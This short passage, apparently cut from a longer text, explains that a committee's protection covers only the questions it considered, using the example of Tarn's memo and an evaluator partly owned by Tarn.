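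The protection covers only what the committee considered. Tarn's memo would help in a dispute about the age of the test, but not in one about whether an evaluator partly owned by Tarn was an outsider, if nobody on the committee had asked that question.
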